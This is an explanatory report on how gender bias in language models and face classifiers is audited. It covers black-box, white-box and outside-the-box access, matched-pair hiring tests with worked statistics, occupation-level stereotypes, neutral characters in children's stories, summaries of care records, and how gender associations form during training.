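# Auditing gender bias in AI systems through interpretability and model access

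## What a gender bias audit is and what auditors can be given access to

A gender bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system treats or describes people differently because of their gender. Auditors, who usually work outside the company that built the system, test it against a stated standard, for example that two applicants with the same record should get the same answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

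Hiring is the usual test case, partly because it already faces legal scrutiny. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose AI software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

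Researchers often don't say what standard a system should meet. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from ten years of leading conferences. Of these, 151 studied gender, and 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a technical metric. An auditor who measures a gap of two percentage points can't call it a pass or a fail until someone has said what the system ought to do.

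### Unequal decisions and unequal descriptions

Researchers use the term allocative harm for unequal decisions, such as giving one person an interview or a higher salary estimate and withholding it from another because of gender. They use representational harm for unequal descriptions, such as a story that makes the nurse a woman and the doctor a man. Ghosh and Wilson trace both terms to 2017 work by Solon Barocas and colleagues.

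Auditors usually test decisions with matched pairs, two inputs that differ only in the gender they signal. Gao and colleagues gave thirteen models pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings and asked for a yes or no on a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes 1.92 percentage points more often for men than for women, a difference called a gender gap. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, so an auditor can't assume which gender a model will favour.

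Descriptions need a different test because they don't contain yes-or-no answers to count. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite short texts, some of which didn't reveal the gender of the person they were about. The models often added a gender to those texts, following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor.

The two kinds of bias can reinforce each other. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, each prompted to act as two kinds of recruiter, gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models' written recommendations also used warmer words for the women and fewer words about drive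 and competence. The difference in wording is weaker evidence of bias because the researchers had put such words into the résumés ("empathetic" for women, "decisive" for men) and the models largely followed them.

A smaller experiment on 300 of the résumés is more informative because Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations they tried. A description that one system writes could therefore cost someone money when another system uses it.

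*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls unequal allocation a direct consequence of unequal representation. That seems too strong, because most recent models in the hiring test favoured women, while models of roughly the same generation still associated "she" with nurses, so a result on one kind of bias is poor evidence about the other.

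### From "My friend is a nurse" to a probability

*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) uses test sentences such as "My friend is a nurse", which doesn't give the friend's gender, to examine how a language model continues them.

The software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "nurse" is typically one token, but a rarer word may take several. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, give the example of "nonbinary" split into "non", "bi" and "nary". A lookup table then replaces each token with a long list of numbers.

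The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. The list for "friend" can include information from "My" but not from "nurse", which comes later, while the list for "nurse" can include information from the whole sentence. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation. Bouchouchi and colleagues take their internal measurements at the last token because its activation draws on everything before it.

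After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(next token = *w*) = exp(*z*<sub>*w*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*v*</sub>)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The continuation will probably include "she", "he" or "they", and the probability of each pronoun depends on how the layers processed "nurse".

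The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how all of these steps are computed, from the lookup table to the final scores. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are recomputed each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of these studies, has about eight billion weights.

Auditors can now look for bias in a model's outputs and in its activations. Expressed bias is a gender difference in the outputs. When Bouchouchi and colleagues generated 60 continuations for each of fourteen jobs with a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the nurses and secretaries were almost all women and the electricians and butchers were men. Encoded bias is a gender association in the activations, which can be measured before the model produces any pronoun. Researchers often look for it along a gender direction, a line through the space of activations that separates male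 from female inputs.

Some papers call expressed bias "extrinsic" and encoded bias "intrinsic", but the usage is inconsistent in borderline cases. For example, many papers classify measures based on next-word probabilities as intrinsic, even though those probabilities are an output.

The distinction between encoded and expressed bias matters because one can shrink without the other. After further training against stereotypes, the same Llama model wrote far more even-handed continuations, but its activations still placed nurses and electricians on opposite sides. Encoded bias is not a harm in itself, but it is a reason to suspect that expressed bias could return with a different prompt or task.

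Interpretability means explaining a model's outputs by examining or changing its internal computation. This differs from asking the model for its reasons, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such self-explanations tend not to match how the model reached its answer. They also give an example of what an internal test could add. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than a set of well-behaved answers. The same reasoning applies to an applicant's gender. However, a model may contain information about gender without using it in a given decision, so finding that information doesn't by itself explain the decision.

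### Levels of access

Auditors can examine only what the developer gives them access to. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, three of which matter most here.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Submit "My friend is a nurse" many times and count the pronouns that come back |
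| White-box | Permission to read and change the weights and activations | Find where "nurse" picks up an association with women, alter it, and see whether the pronouns change |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, internal tests, deployment records | Check how the training text portrays nurses, and what the developer already knew |

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. In a common form, auditors see the model's probabilities as well as its text, so they can compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly, without counting hundreds of samples.

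Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model itself. Even with all the weights, an auditor can't inspect the training data, and an auditor with full documentation may be unable to run the model. How much access an audit needs is disputed, and Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and have white-box access without asking. Publishing the weights does not automatically provide outside-the-box access, such as access to details of the training data. Hafner and colleagues examined sixteen publicly available models and listed the training data as undisclosed for the two from the French company Mistral.

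A full release adds the training data, the code and the training checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. An auditor could run the nurse sentence through each checkpoint to see when "she" became more likely than "he", then search the training data for the text responsible. The final weights alone let an auditor measure the association but not trace how it developed. Writers use "open source" loosely for both kinds of release, so an auditor needs to check what a developer published.

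### Gender Shades, an audit from outside

Black-box access can be enough to find a serious problem. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial image classifiers that label a photographed face as male or female, using only the public interfaces available to any customer. The classifiers came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Their main contribution was the test set. Existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final call on skin type. On the whole set the services were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time, which sounds respectable. Buolamwini and Gebru then split the errors by gender and skin type together:

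| Share misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Comparing errors only by gender would have understated the problem, because most of the errors on women were on darker-skinned women. The bias here is that the service works less well for some people, which is different from an unequal decision or description. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for the standard that performance should be equal across groups or differ only for a justifiable reason.

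The pattern held when Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and the widest spread of skin types. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper, so picture quality might have explained the original result. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

Black-box testing showed whom the errors affected, but not what caused them. The companies' documentation gave no information about the training data. The researchers suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data, but they would have needed outside-the-box access to check this.

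### What a male–female comparison leaves out

The three services offered two gender labels, and the companies did not say whether these referred to gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels, though they called this view of gender reductionist.

Most later work has kept the two gender categories. Hafner and colleagues cite a survey of 176 articles on gender bias in language technology, over 93% of which treated gender as binary. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which covers 304 papers, found the same tendency and also found that most studies look at a single language, usually English. This matters because translation can make a neutral prompt gendered. In French, the speaker of the nurse sentence has to choose between *infirmier* and *infirmière*.

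The gender binary is also built into the measurements. Bouchouchi and colleagues label each continuation female, male or neutral, where "neutral" means that the text doesn't make the gender clear. A continuation about a nonbinary friend would presumably be labeled neutral too, just like one that never mentions gender.

As a result, several kinds of failure go undetected. One is misgendering, or referring to someone with gendered words that don't match their identity. Kotek and colleagues found it in under 5% of rewrites when the original text used "he" or "she". Models changed or added a gender much more often when the original used "they" or no pronoun, so an audit confined to "he" and "she" would miss nearly all of these errors.

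In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 models on eleven sets of pronouns, including newer ones such as "xe" and "ze". Given prompts like "My friend is a doctor", no model produced any of the newer pronouns, and in most models "they" made up no more than about a tenth of the answers. Whether that is bias is debatable, since the newer pronouns are also rare in ordinary text. The results are harder to excuse when the prompt supplied the pronoun. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, continued with the correct pronoun 75% of the time on average, although some of the misses were continuations with no pronoun at all.

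Hafner and colleagues measured the probabilities that models assign to words. After openings such as "The person who has testosterone is", several models gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than random nouns like "windscreen". The models also gave mental illness a higher probability relative to physical illness when a sentence described a nonbinary or transgender person than when the same sentence described a man. A model could show all of these biases and still have no gap between men and women.

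## Testing a model from its outputs alone

An auditor with black-box access can test a model the way economists test human employers, by sending two applications that differ only in the name and comparing the replies. Kline, Rose and Walters did this with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Gao and colleagues followed their design in the hiring test of thirteen models, with a language model in place of the employer. Because each query is separate, a model can evaluate both versions of a candidate without the first affecting the second.

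### Building the pairs

The auditor begins by choosing a decision to test, and that choice can determine which gender comes out ahead. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether to interview a candidate, it said yes to women 1.85 percentage points more often than to men. When Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries, it gave the male versions of their résumés $899 more on average. Both results can be true, since a woman could get the interview and then a lower offer. (Part of the $899 may come from the gender-coded wording in those résumés.)

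Next, the auditor holds everything except gender constant. Gao and colleagues put male and female names on résumés with the same schooling, grades and past jobs, and compared names only within a racial group. They are wary of an earlier study that found no bias. Its résumés came from real people who also differed in education, experience and skills, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a name.

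A first name is a realistic way to signal gender, but it also hints at a person's ethnicity, income and education, so a difference between one Emily and one Ryan may have little to do with gender. Keita and colleagues therefore used hundreds of full names for each group. Titles have a similar problem, since "Mrs." also signals that a woman is married, which affected the salary estimates of one of their five models.

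An explicit line such as "Gender: Female" is unambiguous, but in many countries a real CV wouldn't have one. It can also widen the gap between how often models choose women and men. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a man's CV and a woman's. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time when only the names signalled gender, and 58.9% when each CV also stated it.

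Finally, the auditor repeats the test many times, partly because the software normally picks each token with some randomness. Gao and colleagues removed most of this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Keita and colleagues instead sent some requests again with the same résumé to see how much the answers varied. The auditor also has to test different jobs, names and ways of asking, because a result from one vacancy and one pair of names is weak evidence about others.

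### From changed answers to a gap

In their hiring test, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model they tested, four sets of candidates for each of 6,006 job postings, or 24,024 sets in total. Each set contains one male–female pair with distinctively Black names and one with distinctively White names, which makes 48,048 gender pairs. The paper's abstract mentions only the 24,024 sets, and dividing by that number instead of 48,048 would double the calculated gender gap.

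| GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to the two applications | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same answer to both | 45,471 |
| Yes to the man only | 1,750 |
| Yes to the woman only | 827 |
| Total | 48,048 |

Pairs with the same answer add equally to the men's and women's totals, so they cancel out. The gap comes entirely from the other 2,577, which statisticians call discordant pairs:

gap = (1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 0.0192, or 1.92 percentage points

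The standard error estimates how far this figure would typically move if the auditors drew a fresh sample. With *b* and *c* for the two discordant counts and *N* for the number of pairs, the usual formula gives:

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N* = √(2,577 − 17.7) / 48,048 ≈ 0.00105, or 0.105 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap, here from 1.71 to 2.13 points. If auditors repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap.

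The formula treats the pairs as independent, which isn't quite right because eight pairs share each posting. To account for this, Gao and colleagues used bootstrapping: they drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and recomputed the gap. They did this 2,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. Their interval is also 1.71 to 2.13, so the shared postings made almost no difference. They could matter much more in an audit with only a few postings and hundreds of names.

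To test for significance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than coin flips would:

χ² = (|1,750 − 827| − 1)² / (1,750 + 827) ≈ 330

If gender made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 330 practically rules out chance.

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to decide how large a test to plan. With 300 pairs and the same behaviour from the model, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 4.5 points, and the audit would usually miss the gap. With 5,000 pairs, it would run from about 1.3 to 2.6. An auditor who used unrelated male and female applicants instead of matched pairs would need roughly three times as many applications for the same precision, because much of the variation would come from differences in the vacancies and the candidates' records.

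A statistically significant gap can still be small, and its importance depends on how often the model approves candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so a gap of 1.92 points means it rejected women roughly a quarter more often than men. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, approved only 25% and favoured women by 5.80 points, so women got an interview about a quarter more often than men.

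Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, though the result for Google's Gemma-4-31B is doubtful because its 0.18-point gap is no longer significant after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive when testing thirteen models. The remaining two models, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear gap.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between model generations and suspect that changes in the later stages of training caused it. The claim of a reversal depends on a single model from 2023, though. They also used one fixed prompt, which gave the employer, job title, location and date but no description of the work, so the models had little to match a candidate against.

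### An average near zero can hide opposite gaps

GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the man and the woman in 3,422 pairs, about 7% of the total and more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. It said yes to only the man in 1,738 of these pairs and to only the woman in 1,684, so the differences nearly cancelled. The model therefore looks fair in this test, with an overall gap of 0.11 points and an interval that includes zero. Some of the differences probably reflect particular names rather than gender, which an auditor could check by comparing pairs of male names. Others could reflect a preference for men in some jobs and for women in others, which an overall figure can't show.

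*Automating inequality?*, a study published in PNAS in November 2026, had six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, with each applicant's gender assigned at random. The models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries. The average gender gap in the screening scores was close to zero, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026).

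The results differed by occupation. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report on the study, says that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%.

In a simulated hiring round, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. A small difference in scores can have this effect when many similar applicants are close to the cutoff. The simulation doesn't show that women face the same disadvantage with real employers.

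The arithmetic behind the cancellation is simple:

overall gap = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> (share of applications in occupation *o*) × (gap in occupation *o*)

An auditor can therefore change the overall gap without changing the model, by including more vacancies for nurses or for electricians. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, wants auditors to test each occupation separately, because a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. His comments appear in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the study. His recommendation seems right, though it requires a much larger test, since each occupation needs enough pairs of its own.

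The PNAS researchers also traced how the bias builds up over two steps, writing résumés and scoring them. When the models wrote résumés for women, they put more emphasis on friendliness and helping colleagues. A separate program could identify the assigned gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references. When scoring résumés, the models could rate the same document differently if the researchers changed only the stated gender. The gender differences in suggested salaries didn't cancel out as those in the scores did. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000.

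*Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) had already found job stereotypes using a much larger set of vacancies. The study gave six models, each with seven to nine billion weights, 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal. It told them that "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" were equally qualified and asked which should get an interview. The share of women among the choices ranged from 1.4% for Mistral's Ministral to 87.3% for Google's Gemma 2.

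They then removed the overall gap on purpose. Using the probability that each model gave to choosing the woman, they moved its cutoff until it chose women for exactly half of the advertisements. This adjustment needs grey-box access. To measure what remained, they used the dissimilarity index:

*D* = ½ Σ<sub>*o*</sub> |*F*<sub>*o*</sub>/*F* − *M*<sub>*o*</sub>/*M*|

Here *F*<sub>*o*</sub> is the number of times the model chose the woman in occupation *o*, *F* is the number of times it chose the woman overall, and *M*<sub>*o*</sub> and *M* are the same counts for men. The index is 0 if the chosen women and men are spread across occupations in the same proportions, and 1 if no occupation has both.

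After the adjustment, between 21% and 38% of the women would still have to change occupation to match the men's distribution. Most of the models also chose women for jobs with lower advertised pay, about 9% lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 57% lower for Ministral, although the older Llama-3-8B chose them for better-paid jobs. Only 36% of the advertisements gave a salary, so there is less evidence on pay.

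Opposite effects on different groups of applicants can also be missed. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which An and colleagues had AI models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models favoured women and put Black men at a disadvantage. Comparing all men with all women would show only that men scored lower.

### Why the hiring studies disagree

The average results of these studies point in different directions, partly because the researchers asked the models different questions.

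| Study | What the models saw | What they had to do | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | One candidate and a job title | Say yes or no to an interview | Ten of twelve later models favoured women |
| *Automating inequality?* | AI-written résumés in 98 occupations | Score the applicant | Close to zero |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | A job advertisement and no résumé | Choose Mr. X or Ms. X | Most models favoured men |
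| Rozado, paired CVs | Two CVs side by side | Choose the better candidate | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado, single CVs | One CV | Rate it from 1 to 10 | Women very slightly ahead |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because Rozado used the same CVs and models for both. All 22 models significantly favoured women when comparing CVs side by side. When the models rated the CVs one at a time, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no model had a significant gap.

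A forced choice can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. Suppose a model's internal assessment of two CVs differs by a hundredth of a point. Ratings in whole numbers will usually be the same for both, but a head-to-head choice can go to the same candidate every time. The 56.9% isn't comparable with a gap of 1.92 points in yes-or-no answers. An auditor should use whichever format the employer uses, since neither is correct in general. A test with paired CVs will probably exaggerate the problem if the employer's software scores applicants one by one, while a test with single CVs could miss a bias that matters when a recruiter asks a model to pick between two finalists.

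Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi left out the résumé, so the models saw only the advertisement and the candidates' titles. Their test therefore measures which gender a model associates with a job more than it simulates hiring. This may explain why Llama-3.1-8B chose women for only 41.0% of the advertisements but favoured women by 0.84 points in the interview test, where each candidate had a full record. The vacancies also came from different countries, which may explain part of the difference.

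The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama-3.1-8B to act as a disagreeable person, it chose women 11% of the time, compared with more than 95% when they told it to act as someone very open to new experience. An auditor therefore needs the exact instructions that the employer gives the model. Even the type of gender signal can reverse a result. When a name replaced the explicit statement of gender in the PNAS study, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher ones.

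The order of the candidates often has a larger effect than gender. The models in the side-by-side test chose the first CV 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its preferred position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. An audit that always listed the man in that position would find a large bias towards men. Rozado avoided this by running each pair twice with the names swapped, so that any preference for a position helped men and women equally.

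Swapping removes the effect of position from the gender gap, but it doesn't make the decisions sensible. In *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation*, three models assigning nurses to tasks chose "Candidate A" in all 288 cases. Because the researchers had made half of those candidates male, the models chose men exactly 50.0% of the time.

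The same models did respond to gender in a different test. When the researchers changed the patient in an intimate-care task from a woman to a man, the models switched from a female to a male nurse 57 times and never from a male to a female nurse. Whether this is bias depends on the standard, since a hospital might want to match nurses to patients by gender for such tasks.

Despite their different averages, the studies that looked at separate occupations agree on one thing. Women did better in occupations that already employ many women. Rozado found a correlation of 0.48 between an occupation's share of women and how often the models chose the female candidate, even though women came out ahead in all 70 occupations. A rough way to combine the findings is:

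women's advantage in an occupation ≈ general tilt + stereotype effect × share of women in the occupation

The general tilt towards one gender varies a great deal with the model, the question and the prompt, while the stereotype effect has appeared more consistently. An auditor who reports only an overall gap is therefore mostly measuring the less stable part of the bias. Carrasco Farré suggests that earlier studies contradicted each other because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. But cancelling can't explain a result in which women led everywhere, which also requires a general tilt towards women.

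### Whether a neutral answer is an unbiased one

Models can also avoid gender. Melanie Walsh of the University of Washington and her students gave six models the opening of a story about a talking animal that sets off for a farm, kitchen, river or store. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that 57% of the animals in the 23,800 continuations were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female.

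If a model shouldn't invent a gender that the prompt doesn't give, neutral continuations are correct, and Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, does best, with 85% neutral characters. All six models fail badly if the standard is that children should meet both male and female characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the most female characters, at only 4% of its total.

A single neutral story isn't biased against anyone, but in the other stories about 95% of the animals with a gender were male. Even for Olmo 3, the figure was about 80%. An auditor should therefore report both the share of neutral answers and the gender balance among the others, because a model can give more neutral answers while that balance stays the same.

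Walsh suspects that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and that doing so has "basically erased female animal characters." People who continued similar stories also made every kind of animal male more often than female. Many of the models' neutral characters may therefore have replaced males, but the models still wrote almost no females.

GenderBench (2025), a public collection of gender bias tests, found no shortage of female characters in stories about people. Twelve models wrote about people with given jobs or traits, and most of their characters were women. GPT-4o was among the models in both studies. The twelve models showed small gaps between men and women in hiring, at most 2.7 points in one test, but their writing strongly stereotyped jobs by gender.

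In hiring tests, the equivalent of a neutral answer is a refusal to choose. Llama-3.1-8B declined to pick a candidate for 6% of the Indian advertisements, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi left these out when they calculated the share of women. Leaving refusals out is reasonable as long as auditors report them. If a model refused mainly for jobs where it would otherwise have followed a stereotype, its remaining answers would make it look fairer than it is.

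### What outputs can't show

A black-box test covers only the inputs an auditor thought to try. If 1,000 pairs produce no case in which gender changed the answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of trials. For an employer with a million applicants, that would be 3,000 people. Even this limit holds only for prompts like those tested, and Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiring bias returned once the prompts contained realistic context. Simulated applications also can't show how many real people lost an interview. Measuring that would require an employer's hiring records.

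Outputs are also weak evidence about causes. Swapping a man's name for a woman's on an otherwise identical résumé can prove that the name changed the decision, which is often enough to show unequal treatment. But the test doesn't show whether the model responded to gender itself or to something else it associates with the name. Equal decisions also don't rule out bias encoded in the model.

Most of the proposed explanations for these results are about training. Gao and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training are responsible, Rozado leaves the source open, and Walsh's idea about neutrality concerns what developers intended. Walsh says of the largely proprietary models in the animal study that "we can only poke at them from the outside". Olmo 3, which is open source, is the exception among the six.

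## What public release of a model lets outsiders test

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can examine its internals. A copy is also useful for ordinary black-box tests because it stays the same, costs nothing per query and can run on a machine that holds confidential records. Some developers also publish checkpoints and training data, which outsiders can use to study how a bias got into the model.

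### A copy that doesn't change

A company can update or withdraw a closed model at any time, so an auditor who measures a gender gap in June may be unable to check it in December. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat the test on exactly the same model. If the developer says a newer version is fairer, an auditor can run both and compare them.

Like grey-box access, the weights also give exact probabilities, which helps most with rare answers. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.1% in a sentence about an electrician. In 10,000 sampled continuations, "she" would appear ten times on average, but it could easily appear five or fifteen times by chance.

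Cost starts to matter when a test is large. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, compared 30 open and closed models using more than a million prompts. They left OpenAI's GPT-5-mini out of the largest set of questions because running it would have cost too much. Open models have no usage fees, but researchers need hardware to run them, and limited hardware restricts several of the studies below to small models or short texts.

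Developers of open models often publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. Jeong and colleagues had twelve such pairs from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, so they could measure what the further training changed. They couldn't make this comparison for the closed models because they had only the finished versions.

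Open weights also make it practical to repeat a test across many models, languages and settings. In 2026 researchers tested which genders 24 open-weight models associated with traits such as dominance, weakness and giftedness, with nonbinary people among the possible answers. They ran the tests in English, German, Russian, Czech, Albanian and Serbian. Traditional stereotypes appeared with varying strength, and the associations with nonbinary people differed substantially between languages. The researchers also varied sampling settings such as temperature, and concluded that the associations come from the models' weights rather than from random word selection.

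### Summaries of real care records

Some of the most relevant test material is confidential. Care services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarise case notes, which can span decades. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used a London local authority's real notes about older people to test whether such summaries depend on the person's gender.

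Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, ran open models inside a secure environment because data protection rules didn't allow the use of more powerful cloud computers. The same rules would have prevented an auditor from sending the notes to a closed model on a company's servers.

Rickman selected notes of 200 to 500 words and removed those that mentioned domestic violence or wouldn't make sense with the gender changed, such as notes mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3 then rewrote each note with the other gender. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences differed in length, not counting words like "man" and "woman", which left 617 pairs. Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019, each summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

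The male and female versions of each note used the same health terms, so any consistent difference between their summaries came from the summarising model. Rickman compared the summaries' tone, topics and word frequencies. Rickman also tested three programs for scoring tone on the original notes, and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions differently.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma showed the most of the four models:

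| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The word "text" is so common in summaries about women because Gemma often began them by describing the document ("The text describes...") where it would have described a man directly. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

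The totals differ by only about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. The individual omissions are more worrying, because a care manager deciding how urgently someone needs help may read only one summary. Rickman found 18 invented medical terms across all four models, so Gemma's gap comes mainly from leaving out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men. The study didn't test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

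Llama 3's result is encouraging, but the model had also tidied the notes and swapped the genders. The text it summarised was therefore partly in its own style, which may have helped it. The measures could also miss subtler differences in framing.

Rickman couldn't publish the real notes, but released the code and about 400 synthetic notes, so other researchers can repeat a version of the test with the same models. On the synthetic notes, Gemma again showed significant differences and Llama 3 didn't. The comparison needed only inputs and outputs, but open weights let Rickman run the models where the real notes were kept.

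### When a gender association forms

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 16 models with 154 checkpoints each so that researchers can follow training from start to finish. It also provides the training data and the order in which it was used.

The most detailed account of how a gender association forms comes from a much smaller model. *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, describes training an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, on 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia. At many points during training, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could separate male words from female ones, such as "son" and "daughter", using the lists of numbers that the model's lookup table assigned to them. The classifier was right about 85% of the time after one pass and 93%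 after three.

The thesis divides this process into three phases. During roughly the first 30% of the first pass, the position in the 650-number list that best separated male from female words kept changing. The model then settled on one position and gradually rearranged its words around it. After about three passes, it mostly strengthened the distinction. By then, the number at that position identified gender about 90% of the time. That number mainly marked words as female, while information about male words was spread across the rest of the list.

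Jobs acquired a gender at different times. "Nurse" became associated with women earlier than "receptionist", although both ended up strongly female. Because the researchers had the training text, they could look for a reason: "nurse" appeared 783 times and "receptionist" only 66. "Nurse" also had a stronger link to female words, as measured by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

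Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of finding the two words near each other. The PMI is zero if this happens as often as expected by chance, and positive if it happens more often. Comparing only two words can't separate the two possible explanations, frequency and association. Across 54 occupations, a word's frequency was the best predictor of its measured bias early in training, but became less useful later. By the end of the first pass, the model's associations correlated at about 0.5 with the shares of women and men in American jobs.

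These phases may not apply to current models. Van der Wal repeated parts of the work on BERT and a small Pythia model, which use the transformer design behind today's language models. In those two models, no single position captured gender as well, and capturing it took up to a tenth of the positions.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed larger models through more than 780 checkpoints, most of them from Pythia and OLMo 2, a fully open family from the Allen Institute. Early checkpoints often couldn't answer multiple-choice questions, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities of two sentences, one with a stereotype and one without. A model with no preference would give the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 50% of pairs.

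In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply during the first 7% of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict general text. It changed little after that, even during the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions. The model also tended to show stronger stereotypes on pairs whose stereotyped wording had a higher PMI in the training data. This suggests that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning which words occur together.

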